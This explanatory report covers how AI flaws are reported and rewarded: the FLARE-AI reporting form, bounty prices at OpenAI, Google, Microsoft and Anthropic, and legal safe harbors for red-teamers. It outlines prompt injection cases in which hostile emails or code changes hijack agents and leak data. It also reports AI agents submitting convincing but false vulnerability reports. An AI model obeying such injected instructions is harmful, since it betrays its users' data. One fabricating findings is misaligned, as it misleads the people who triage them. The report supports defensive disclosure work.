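A policy helps only if a researcher can find it and send a usable report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined this practical side by comparing 12 prominent reporting systems. Two belonged to OpenAI, one to Anthropic and one to Google. The other eight belonged to organizations that coordinate security reports or collect AI incidents, such as CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the AI Incident Database.

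Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest included staff of bounty platforms, incident databases and child safety groups. Most of the organisations were North American or European.

Many AI researchers didn't know that some of these channels existed. Those who did could be unsure which to use, since OpenAI's two forms can cover the same problem and each organisation classifies flaws and harms in its own way. Only three of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports, and Anthropic's was the only company form among them. Nine had some route to public disclosure.

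The forms ranged from seven fields in OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 in one run by MITRE, a non-profit that helps to administer the CVE system. The consultation showed that they vary so much because researchers wanted short forms, saying long ones would put people off, while companies wanted enough detail to act on. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version and how the user had reached it, because the same model may run on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name, so the person checking a report could easily test the wrong version.

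The forms also did little to help with flaws that affect several companies. Eight of the 12 systems, including three of the four company forms, had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the researcher had published the finding or planned to, which would help a company decide how urgently to act.

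Few systems gave any guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children produced by an image generator. A researcher who attaches such an image as evidence could commit a crime by reporting the flaw.

### How one report could reach several companies

FLARE-AI, the team's open-source reporting form, first asks whether the flaw has caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. For someone who wants to tell only OpenAI, this is slightly more work than the Bugcrowd form, which has four compulsory fields.

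FLARE-AI helps when a flaw affects several products. Suppose a researcher finds, as Guan did, that text in a proposed code change can hijack three companies' coding tools. The researcher would describe the attack once and select the three tools. FLARE-AI would then suggest recipients, such as the three makers, CERT/CC and relevant databases, and the researcher would choose among them. The system would send each chosen recipient a copy through its official email address or a direct link to its software. Because the report is machine-readable, recipients can load it into their own tracking systems and convert it to their own categories.

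Someone reporting an unfixed flaw must also consider who shouldn't receive the details. FLARE-AI's design would give incident databases only public information and reserve the full technical account for developers. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers. Researchers can also download the finished report and send it themselves.

An earlier proposal, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), relied more on a central office. Its Disclosure Coordination Center would receive standard reports and pass them to every affected company, because a flaw in one AI system often exists in similar ones. FLARE-AI lets the researcher choose the recipients but can still involve a coordinator. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a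 report sent to CERT/CC goes to specialists who can look for the same weakness elsewhere, contact companies the researcher hadn't thought of and issue CVEs. Their ability to issue CVEs could be useful when, as in Guan's case, none of the companies does so.

Most of this was still a plan when the form was launched. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre called the form a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). They estimated that filling in separate forms for a dozen companies could take a researcher a day or more. The time saving is believable, but nobody has yet measured whether the shared form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which helped the team remove confusing questions. The people who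 judged the existing systems inadequate also designed the form, so an outside evaluation would be particularly useful.

The form would probably have saved McDonald and Bar Or some work when they reported Whisper Leak, but it couldn't have made the unresponsive providers reply. A report can also fail after reaching the right recipient, as PromptArmor's report on OpenAI's log viewer did.

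## What companies pay for and what researchers gain

A company can welcome reports of prompt injection in its policy but pay very little for them. Its bounty prices are a better guide to its priorities, because setting them requires the company to decide the relative value of different kinds of flaws. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all changed their prices since 2023, and the changes show fairly well which findings they came to want.

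### OpenAI's two programmes

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, two days after Rehberger had reported the picture leak by email. OpenAI (2023) offered $200 for minor flaws and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones, and hired Bugcrowd to handle reports and payments. The rules quoted by TechTarget excluded the content of prompts and answers unless it had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service. OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs".

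The picture leak arguably met that exception, since anyone could watch the stolen text arrive on another server. But bounties don't cover features, and OpenAI had described the display of pictures as a feature.

A day after the launch, Fortune (2023) counted 14 accepted flaws. Most of the rewards were $200 to $300, but a single award of $6,500 raised the average to $1,287.50.

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) lists, near the top of the risks covered, text from an attacker that hijacks someone else's agent and makes it do harm or leak the user's data. Jailbreaks are still excluded. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme pays up to $7,500 for a serious, consistently reproducible flaw if the report also recommends a remedy, and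 OpenAI decides the amount.

OpenAI took almost three years to name the sort of attack Rehberger described in 2023 and set a reward for it. The reward is modest, with a limit of $7,500. OpenAI had by then raised its top reward for security flaws fivefold, to $100,000, a change mentioned in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. It raised its rewards again in November 2026. The new limits are $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and $100,000 for exceptional finds, according to Schock's *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (2026). Bonuses can bring the maximum to $172,000, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). It is unclear whether the $7,500 limit rose too.

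OpenAI can move a report from one programme to the other, so a researcher's pay may depend on how the reviewers describe the flaw. The limit is $7,500 if they describe it as someone manipulating the model, but it could be several times higher if they describe it as a page sending data to strangers.

### An attack that works 30% of the time

To qualify for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, a prompt injection has to work in at least half of all attempts, but an attack below that threshold can still succeed against most of its targets. Suppose a hostile email hijacks an agent 30% of the time. The finder earns nothing, yet an attacker who sent the email to 1,000 people, each with an agent that read it once, could expect about 300 victims. If the attacker sent it three times and the attempts were independent, the expected number of victims would rise to about 657 (1,000 × (1 − 0.7³)).

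The rule makes sense because triagers can't make hundreds of attempts to confirm a rare attack. But a short test is unreliable for borderline cases. In ten attempts, an attack that works 30% of the time will succeed at least five times about 15% of the time, and one that works 60% of the time will succeed fewer than five times about 17% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts to make.

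A sliding scale would avoid the all-or-nothing cutoff. Google's earlier rules for AI flaws set the reward by impact and probability. A finding rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, while medium on both earned $1,337 and low on both earned only a public credit. Google judged probability by what the attacker needed and whether the victim would notice. It could have counted the model's unreliability as part of probability too, and paid less for the 30% attack instead of nothing.

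The threshold also gives researchers a reason to keep improving an attack until it works more than half the time. This produces better evidence, but it also makes the attack more useful to criminals if the report leaks.

### Google pays by the damage done

Google began rewarding reports about AI on 26 October 2023. Google (2023) presented the step as part of carrying out the voluntary commitments it and other companies had made at the White House in July. Researchers had been publishing prompt injections for more than a year by then, but Google cited government pressure rather than their work.

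Google had paid over $430,000 for reports of AI-related issues by October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). Most of that may have come from about a week in April 2025, when an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. If the larger total includes the event, everyone else who reported AI flaws to Google over two years shared roughly $30,000. The total may exclude some of the Tokyo rewards, though, because they could have come from other budgets. Either way, the sums are small for Google, which paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025 alone.

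Kotsovinos and Flynn announced a separate AI programme with its own price list. The top base award is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. SecurityWeek lists $15,000 for the same attack on a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules. Stealing sensitive data pays at most $15,000 for flagship and standard products and $10,000 for the rest. Multipliers can raise the top award to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

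Google's exclusion of prompt injections is narrow. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions two that qualify for a bounty: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises somebody's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google seems to exclude injections that only change what the model writes and to pay for those that harm someone. Google says feedback from researchers shaped the new programme, so the case that outsiders had influence is stronger here than in 2023.

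Google's rewards for AI flaws are still low compared with its other rewards. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a researcher who gains full administrative control of Google's cloud can earn $250,000. Someone who controlled the cloud could harm far more people than someone who hijacked a few Gemini sessions, so the gap doesn't prove that Google undervalues AI flaws.

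### Microsoft's and Anthropic's terms

Microsoft's bounties now favor AI-specific flaws less than they did at first. When Microsoft launched a bounty for Bing's AI features in October 2023, it offered the top reward of $15,000 for the best reports of "inference manipulation", which means steering a model's answers, according to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*. The top reward has since doubled to $30,000, but Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* now reserves it for flaws such as code injection. Inference manipulation pays at most $8,000, the same as cross-site scripting, an old website flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser.

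Microsoft pays up to $12,000 for reports of information disclosure, and gives each report only the highest award it qualifies for. A researcher who shows that a prompt injection steals another user's data may therefore earn more than one who shows only that Copilot followed the injected instructions. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for injections that affect only the attacker, or for attacks that reveal the system prompt.

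Those terms cover the consumer Copilot. Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product in which Aim Labs found EchoLeak, from 17 February to 18 March 2026. It was open only to participants in Microsoft's Zero Day Quest hacking event and paid nothing for moderate flaws. Microsoft evidently also paid for reports outside this bounty, since Rehberger received one for a leak in the same product that he had reported the previous October.

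| Programme | Highest reward | Most for stealing a user's data through an injection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety (March 2026) | $7,500 | $7,500, if the attack works at least half the time |
| OpenAI, security (November 2026) | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | depends on whether OpenAI treats it as a security flaw |
| Google, AI products (October 2025) | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | $15,000 before multipliers |
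| Microsoft, consumer Copilot (2026) | $30,000 | $12,000 if it counts as information disclosure |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot event (2026) | $30,000 | $8,000 |

Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. A researcher whose report leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation may receive $100, the amount Guan received. Flaws in its GitHub Actions tools normally count as "non-core". So do flaws in products in beta or research preview for the first month after release, although outside testing could be most useful then.

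Anthropic also warns in the policy that it is working on a general fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's requests for permission to run commands, and that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Paying repeatedly for one flaw would be wasteful, and unlike Ayush Paul, researchers at least learn this before they start. But outsiders now have little financial reason to check whether the fix covers every variant.

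Google doesn't pay for issues it already knows about, and Microsoft usually doesn't pay for patterns for which it is investigating broad mitigations. These rules reward researchers for finding individual leaks and discourage them from working on the underlying weaknesses, such as the one in Microsoft's list of trusted sites.

AI companies sometimes offer more for jailbreaks than for attacks that steal data, but only in special contests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its questions about biological and chemical dangers. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to the same amount for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards on weapons. That is more than three times OpenAI's limit for a prompt injection that steals a stranger's email. These jailbreaks are much harder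 to achieve, and the companies have good reason to fear a weapons recipe more than one stolen mailbox. Still, the difference gives researchers a financial reason to work on jailbreaks rather than data theft.

### What a $500 award is worth

Typical payments are far below the limits. A few days after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, DIGIT found that the programme had rewarded two reports, with an average of $500. OpenAI's older security programme had paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the older programme rewarded 409 flaws in three years. At the recent average, those rewards would total about $242,000, less than Google awarded at its Tokyo event, though a few large awards could make the true total much higher.

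Suppose a report takes 20 hours, including ideas that lead nowhere, making the attack reliable, writing it up and answering the triager's questions. Suppose also that a company pays for one report in three. At $500 an award, the researcher earns

500 × ⅓ ÷ 20 ≈ $8.33 an hour

before tax. A working year of 2,000 hours would produce 100 reports, about 33 awards and roughly $16,700.

Both assumptions are invented. A very skilled person who needs five hours per report and gets paid for two reports in three would make about $67 an hour. If every award were the $7,500 maximum, the slower researcher would earn $125 an hour, but only a few findings can earn that much. Google's 2025 rewards averaged about $24,000 per researcher across all its programmes, though a handful of very large ones probably account for much of the total. Some people live on bounties, but for most, finding AI flaws at these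 prices is a sideline, so those who keep at it usually have another income or another reason to do it.

### Reputation, contracts and sales

Companies give some of the other rewards themselves. In December 2024 Microsoft offered researchers whose reports earned no money a chance at public acknowledgement, merchandise and points towards its list of most valuable researchers. A high rank can also lead to money. Microsoft invited the top researchers on several of its leaderboards to its 2025 Zero Day Quest event, which had awards only for participants. Unranked researchers could also qualify through an open challenge.

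A talk at Black Hat or DEF CON also lets potential employers and clients see a researcher's work. For a small firm, one new customer could be worth more than years of $500 awards.

Many of the firms in this history, including Preamble, PromptArmor and Varonis, sell something related to what they publish, so a widely read article about a leak in Copilot or Notion also advertises the firm. Sometimes a company that needs testing becomes a customer. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that the security firm Cathedral would help test its defenses, a role in which Cathedral is not independent of OpenAI. OpenAI also quoted Cathedral's chief executive praising OpenAI for the example it was setting.

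Bounty money and publicity can conflict. OpenAI's 2023 programme did not let participants release information about the flaws they found, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ethical Hackers Could Earn up to $20,000 Uncovering ChatGPT Vulnerabilities*. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it gives written permission. A freelancer who needs a $500 bounty may accept a long silence. A security firm can easily give up the bounty and has much more to gain from publishing, so it is in a much stronger position when a company stalls. This may be one reason firms wrote so many of the published accounts.

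### How these incentives can distort findings

The first effect of these incentives is on what people test. A leak in ChatGPT will interest journalists, but the same leak in an obscure recruitment tool probably won't, even if the tool holds more sensitive data. Google's higher rewards for flagship products also encourage people to test well-known products. OpenAI has started time-limited campaigns that pay extra for flaws in new features. These could do some good, since so many of the leaks in ChatGPT and Copilot came from newly added features.

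Firms also have a reason to look for problems their own products can detect. A company that sells monitoring gains less from finding a problem that can be fixed by switching off a feature.

Framing is easier to observe. On 25 November 2026, six days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Newsweek published *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026). The firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Some were in software from Amazon Web Services. Matthews notes that the researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. The flaws may well be serious, and many had no fix yet. But other companies had written the faulty software, and a reader who saw only the headline would probably have blamed Anthropic. Newsweek's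 editors may have chosen that emphasis, though Alt Security also benefited from it.

A finding can be true even when the researcher has a commercial motive. Aim Security had products to sell when it published EchoLeak, and the flaw was real. AI companies have the opposite incentive, to call a flaw theoretical or say that nobody exploited it, and outsiders usually can't check their logs.

Readers without technical training can check whether the company has confirmed the fault, for example in an advisory, a CVE or a dated fix, and whose software contained it. The report should say what the victim had to do, which model and settings the researchers used and how often the attack worked. Readers can also look at the website of the firm that published the report to see what it sells. If the report recommends that type of product, the recommendation needs support from someone who doesn't sell it.

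### The surge of automated reports

By 2026 language models had become good at finding flaws in code, and also at writing convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist. Bugcrowd, which triages reports for OpenAI, saw submissions more than quadruple over three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were wrong or of poor quality. The project behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had stopped paying for reports in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. By May the Internet Bug Bounty had also paused submissions (ThaiCERT, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*). GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

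Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, said that AI agents sometimes misled experienced researchers as well as beginners, and that some developers had built systems that scanned for flaws and submitted reports without human involvement.

Google's open-source programme pays people who report flaws in software whose code Google publishes, such as the programming language Go. In March it reported a "massive surge" of AI-generated reports. Some described impossible ways of triggering a flaw, and others found real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google asked for stronger proof and stopped paying for some minor flaws. These changes were not enough, and from 1 October the programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. Google said that the "vast majority" of automated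 submissions were invalid and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

Google's AI programme stayed open during this pause. The open-source programme also still takes reports about the supply chain, meaning ways someone could tamper with software before it reaches users. Poireault (2026) adds in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google sends flaws in open-source projects closely tied to its AI products to the AI programme. Someone who found that a hostile email could hijack Gemini could still report it in November 2026.

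Google has also cut some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser to a tenth of their former value, SecurityWeek reports, while raising the top Android reward to $1.5 million. It still expected to pay out more in total than in 2025. Simple flaws have become easy to find, and Google now wants outsiders to spend their time on difficult ones.

Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*, argues that reports have become a commodity and that checking and fixing flaws is what matters. He may be right, but he was writing on the blog of Xint, a security firm with an interest in selling more than reports.

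### What the surge means for careful reporters

The most immediate effect is delay. Suppose a triage team can check 100 reports a week and normally receives 100, of which 20 are valid. If 400 arrive each week for three weeks and none of the extra ones are valid, the valid share falls from 20% to 5%, and the team ends up with 900 unread reports, or nine weeks of work. Reviewers can dismiss some bad reports in minutes, which shortens the queue, but a reviewer who is used to dismissing 19 reports in 20 is more likely to dismiss the good one as well. The surge can't explain every such failure, because Bugcrowd and HackerOne closed PromptArmor's reports on OpenAI's log viewer and Notion in December 2025, about three months before the jump in March.

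Honest researchers will also lose more awards to duplicates as AI leads more people to the same flaws. Anthropic's bounty, for example, pays only for the first report of a flaw. Companies are searching harder too, and one of Google's AI agents has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in the company's websites. If duplicates cut the share of paid reports in the earlier example from one in three to one in six, the researcher's return would fall from $8.33 to about $4.17 an hour.

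Stricter proof requirements should help researchers who already work carefully. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every submission and may close unchecked AI-written reports as not applicable, but it doesn't forbid researchers from using AI. HackerOne's chief executive has seen more AI-assisted reports, both good and bad. A model can do some of the tedious work, such as running an injection 50 times and counting the successes. A report that includes those counts and a record of test data arriving at the researcher's own server is hard to mistake for a fabricated one.

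Newcomers will probably find it harder to earn bounties. If companies move more of their bounties into private schemes and invitation-only events, they will rely on past results to decide whom to trust. A student reporting a first finding has no past results, and the report may wait behind hundreds of worthless ones.

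## Legal protection for outside testing

When a researcher tests a system in the hope of earning $500 for a report, the company can close the researcher's account and sometimes sue, and prosecutors may investigate. A safe harbor removes part of this risk, but only about one in five of the companies in the Edinburgh survey promised not to take legal action against good-faith testers.

### What a tester risks

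Researchers who break a company's terms of service are most likely to lose their accounts, because the company can suspend them without going to court. This does the most harm when a researcher needs the same account for other work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of seven AI companies and found that the terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. Only three of the seven had a visible way to appeal a suspension. Breaking the terms also breaches a contract, so the company could in principle sue.

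The main US computer misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids using a computer without authorisation or in ways that exceed it. The law allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that even a legitimate user who tested an AI service in ways its terms forbade might be breaking this law. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the law more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. Under that ruling, people who may use a computer exceed their authorisation if they enter parts of it that are closed to them, but not if they use the open parts for a forbidden purpose. The court didn't decide whether a contract alone can close part of a system. In 2022 the Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

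Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Fraud law may matter too. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that deceptive research can bring back some of the criminal risk that narrower use of the other two laws had reduced. A hostile email with hidden instructions is arguably deceptive, so it is safer to send one only to people who have agreed to take part, as Rehberger did in the 2023 ChatGPT demonstration.

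The table is a rough guide to US law. Its last column relies on the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

| What the tester does | Suspension or breach of terms | Computer misuse law | Anti-circumvention law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacks an assistant on their own account, with invented data | possible | low risk | unlikely to apply |
| Opens a new account after a ban | likely if the company notices | uncertain | unlikely to apply |
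| Reaches a stranger's data | likely | serious risk | depends on the method |
| Breaks a login system | likely | serious risk | could apply |

Most prompt injection tests don't need anyone else's data. A researcher can fill a mailbox with invented secrets, send it a hostile email and have the assistant leak the secrets to the researcher's own server. In that case, the main concern is the terms of service. But Goyal's 2026 attack could take over the account of anyone who opened a shared ChatGPT conversation, and trying it on a stranger would probably be unauthorised access even if the aim was to warn OpenAI.

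Researchers can also come across other people's data by accident. Longpre and colleagues' proposed rules would require them to stop, report the flaw immediately and delete their copies. Anthropic asks testers, in a disclosure policy quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, to do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw and not to exfiltrate data. Read literally, this would forbid almost any demonstration of data theft. The ban presumably doesn't cover the tester's own data, since Anthropic paid Guan for showing that an attacker could steal keys.

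### A pledge, a proposal and one quick change

In July 2023, several AI companies promised the White House that they would "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Google cited this pledge when it began paying for reports of AI flaws that October. A company could keep the promise by offering a bounty and still ban people whose research fell outside the bounty's scope.

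In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical safe harbor for good-faith research on security, bias and harmful output. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would treat such research as authorised, waive the terms that forbade it and not sue. Under the technical one, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, would reinstate any it had suspended wrongly and would offer an appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for these protections, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

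According to the researchers, OpenAI saw an early draft before the paper was published and then, in late January 2024, extended its safe harbor for security research to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". They thought the new scope was still ambiguous, but the change closely matches part of what they had requested. Few cases in this history connect an outside proposal to a company's decision so directly.

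The other companies did not follow as readily. At the time of the paper, Anthropic's and Meta's safe harbors covered only security research, and both companies reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That makes the promise much less useful, because a company can withdraw it in the kind of dispute where the researcher needs it. Three months later, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that multiple companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them. In a February 2025 brief for Stanford HAI, six of the paper's authors still called companies' progress on the White House pledge uneven.

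### The request for a copyright exemption

Researchers also tried to change the law. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions from section 1201. In the round that began in 2023, Jonathan Weiss requested one for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy asked the Office to also cover research on other harmful output. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but these groups feared it would not apply to this work. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included the licensing bodies for DVD and Blu-ray copy protection, which worried that the exemption would extend to any disc player with AI in it.

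The Copyright Office considered three barriers that researchers said they had to get around, and concluded that section 1201 probably didn't apply to any of them:

- Someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with a valid password. Most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention, even if the person had no permission.
- Limits on how fast a user can send requests don't work like a lock, and a researcher can often stay within them simply by waiting.
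- Safeguards against harmful answers don't require a key either. An almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass them, and the system seems to process a jailbreak like any other text.

The last point should help people who test prompt injection, although the request was mainly about jailbreaks. A model also processes an injected instruction the same way it processes the rest of a document.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office, agreed, except that it thought using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt would count as circumvention. Under that interpretation, a researcher could break the law by extracting Copilot's system prompt, even though Microsoft had told John Russell that revealing it didn't meet the company's criteria for a vulnerability.

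In October 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress accepted its recommendations in full, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Office's main reason was that companies' terms and account bans were what hindered researchers, and an exemption would not remove them. It quoted Longpre and colleagues' own statement that legal protection doesn't prevent suspensions. It also worried that an unnecessary exemption might imply that people without one were breaking the law. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Office's Suzy Wilson says the decision was not a judgement on the research itself.

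Supporters had argued that fear of section 1201 was enough to deter researchers, but the Office wanted an example of someone abandoning a project because of it. Such examples are hard to find, since people rarely publish anything about projects they drop. But the supporters' own evidence included several studies that had tested ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without apparent trouble, so the Office had good reason to doubt that the copyright law was the main obstacle.

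The refusal partly reassured researchers, because the Office had said they probably didn't need an exemption. But its opinion doesn't bind the courts, and Klyman and colleagues point out that researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The existing security exemption is also of limited use for testing a hosted chatbot, because it requires either a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission. A tester who sends prompts to OpenAI's servers has only the second option, so legal protection depends largely on the company's permission.

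In the current round, petitions closed on 24 August 2026 and supporters' evidence is due on 7 December, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Anyone who missed the August deadline for requesting a new exemption will probably have to wait another three years.

### HackerOne's standard promise

The bounty platform HackerOne has offered companies a standard safe harbor for security research since 2022. On 20 January 2026 it added the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which covers tests of unintended output and ways around safety measures. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action against researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if somebody else brings a claim over authorised research.

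HackerOne's guidance cites the 2024 proposals and a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, among the works that recommend extending safe harbors to AI research. It also addresses the weakness in Anthropic's and Meta's 2024 terms by saying that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith and may not withdraw the protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common research practice, but the guidance doesn't name anyone to settle the matter if that fails.

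Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas new programmes get its older security safe harbor automatically. HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the AI version, and it is not publicly clear which AI companies, if any, have adopted it since. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor. A researcher can check whether a company has adopted it by looking for a badge on the company's HackerOne page.

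### What the promise leaves uncovered

A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it. When PromptArmor tested Superhuman's email assistant, its attack sent the stolen text out through a Google form. Superhuman could have promised not to sue over such a test, but it could not have made that promise for Google. HackerOne's framework likewise applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Many assistants run on another company's model and connect to several outside services, so one test may need permission from several companies.

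A company also can't prevent prosecutors from bringing charges. Its statement that it authorised the research should still help the researcher, because the main offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on a lack of authorisation. The statement would not help with crimes that don't depend on the company's permission, such as getting an image generator to produce illegal images. The Justice Department's 2022 policy offers some protection, but the department can change it. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy also "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

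Many promises of legal protection cover only security research. Suppose two people test an assistant that helps employers choose between job applicants. One shows that a maliciously written CV makes it leak salary notes, which is a security flaw. The other shows that it ranks women lower than equally qualified men. A safe harbor for security research would protect the person who found the leak but might not protect the one who found the bias. HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research is meant to protect both, but a company that adopts it still decides which products people may test and could exclude its chatbot.

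### Why companies keep limits

Companies have difficulty telling researchers from attackers. Hundreds of prompts designed to make a model leak data look much the same whether the account holder plans to report the flaw or exploit it. Longpre and colleagues accept that the terms of service deter malicious users, but object that they also restrict good-faith research. They argue that a safe harbor would still leave attackers exposed to legal action, because it would protect only people who had followed the disclosure rules. A company would still have to distinguish researchers from attackers when deciding whether to suspend an account.

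They propose letting researchers register their plans in advance. If the company's systems flagged an account, its staff could compare the activity with the plan, and a suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Universities or non-profits could also vet researchers so that the company didn't choose its own critics. However, the suggested criteria include whether the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution. The university researchers around Greshake would have qualified easily, but Rehberger, Guan and PromptArmor might not have. The proposed legal safe harbor avoids this problem because it depends on researchers' conduct, regardless of where they work.

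Companies also want to protect users' data and their own trade secrets. Anthropic says it asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication to prevent harm to its services and customers. The Copyright Office also mentioned computing costs as a concern, since a company has to pay when people it hasn't authorised use its models heavily. Klyman and colleagues report that many legal teams are cautious about offering protection that no law requires.

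OpenAI also runs a network of outside testers chosen from applicants. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI commissions the work and decides who does it, and that some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. This gives OpenAI more control over access, but members are not independent while they do the work.

### Bans and threats on record

The best-documented bans concern copyright. The artist Reid Southen, who later co-wrote the safe harbor paper, showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce close copies of existing works. The company banned Southen repeatedly, including from two accounts opened to finish the project, and kept the subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten users who tried to infringe copyright with legal action or a permanent ban. Elsewhere in the terms, it warned people whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find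 You and collect that money from You".

Account suspensions have also limited research on jailbreaks. *Masterkey*, a study described by the Copyright Office, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspensions. It reported no such problem with the OpenAI, Microsoft and Google chatbots it tested.

The closest documented case for prompt injection involves Eurostar, a train operator rather than an AI developer. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that the security firm Pen Test Partners found several flaws in Eurostar's customer service chatbot, including prompt injection, and published them on 22 December 2025. The firm says Eurostar told it that its actions could be seen as blackmail, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot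 flaw disclosure* (2025). It had reported the flaws under Eurostar's own disclosure policy. Eurostar has since fixed the flaws and says that the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts and that no data was at risk, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*.

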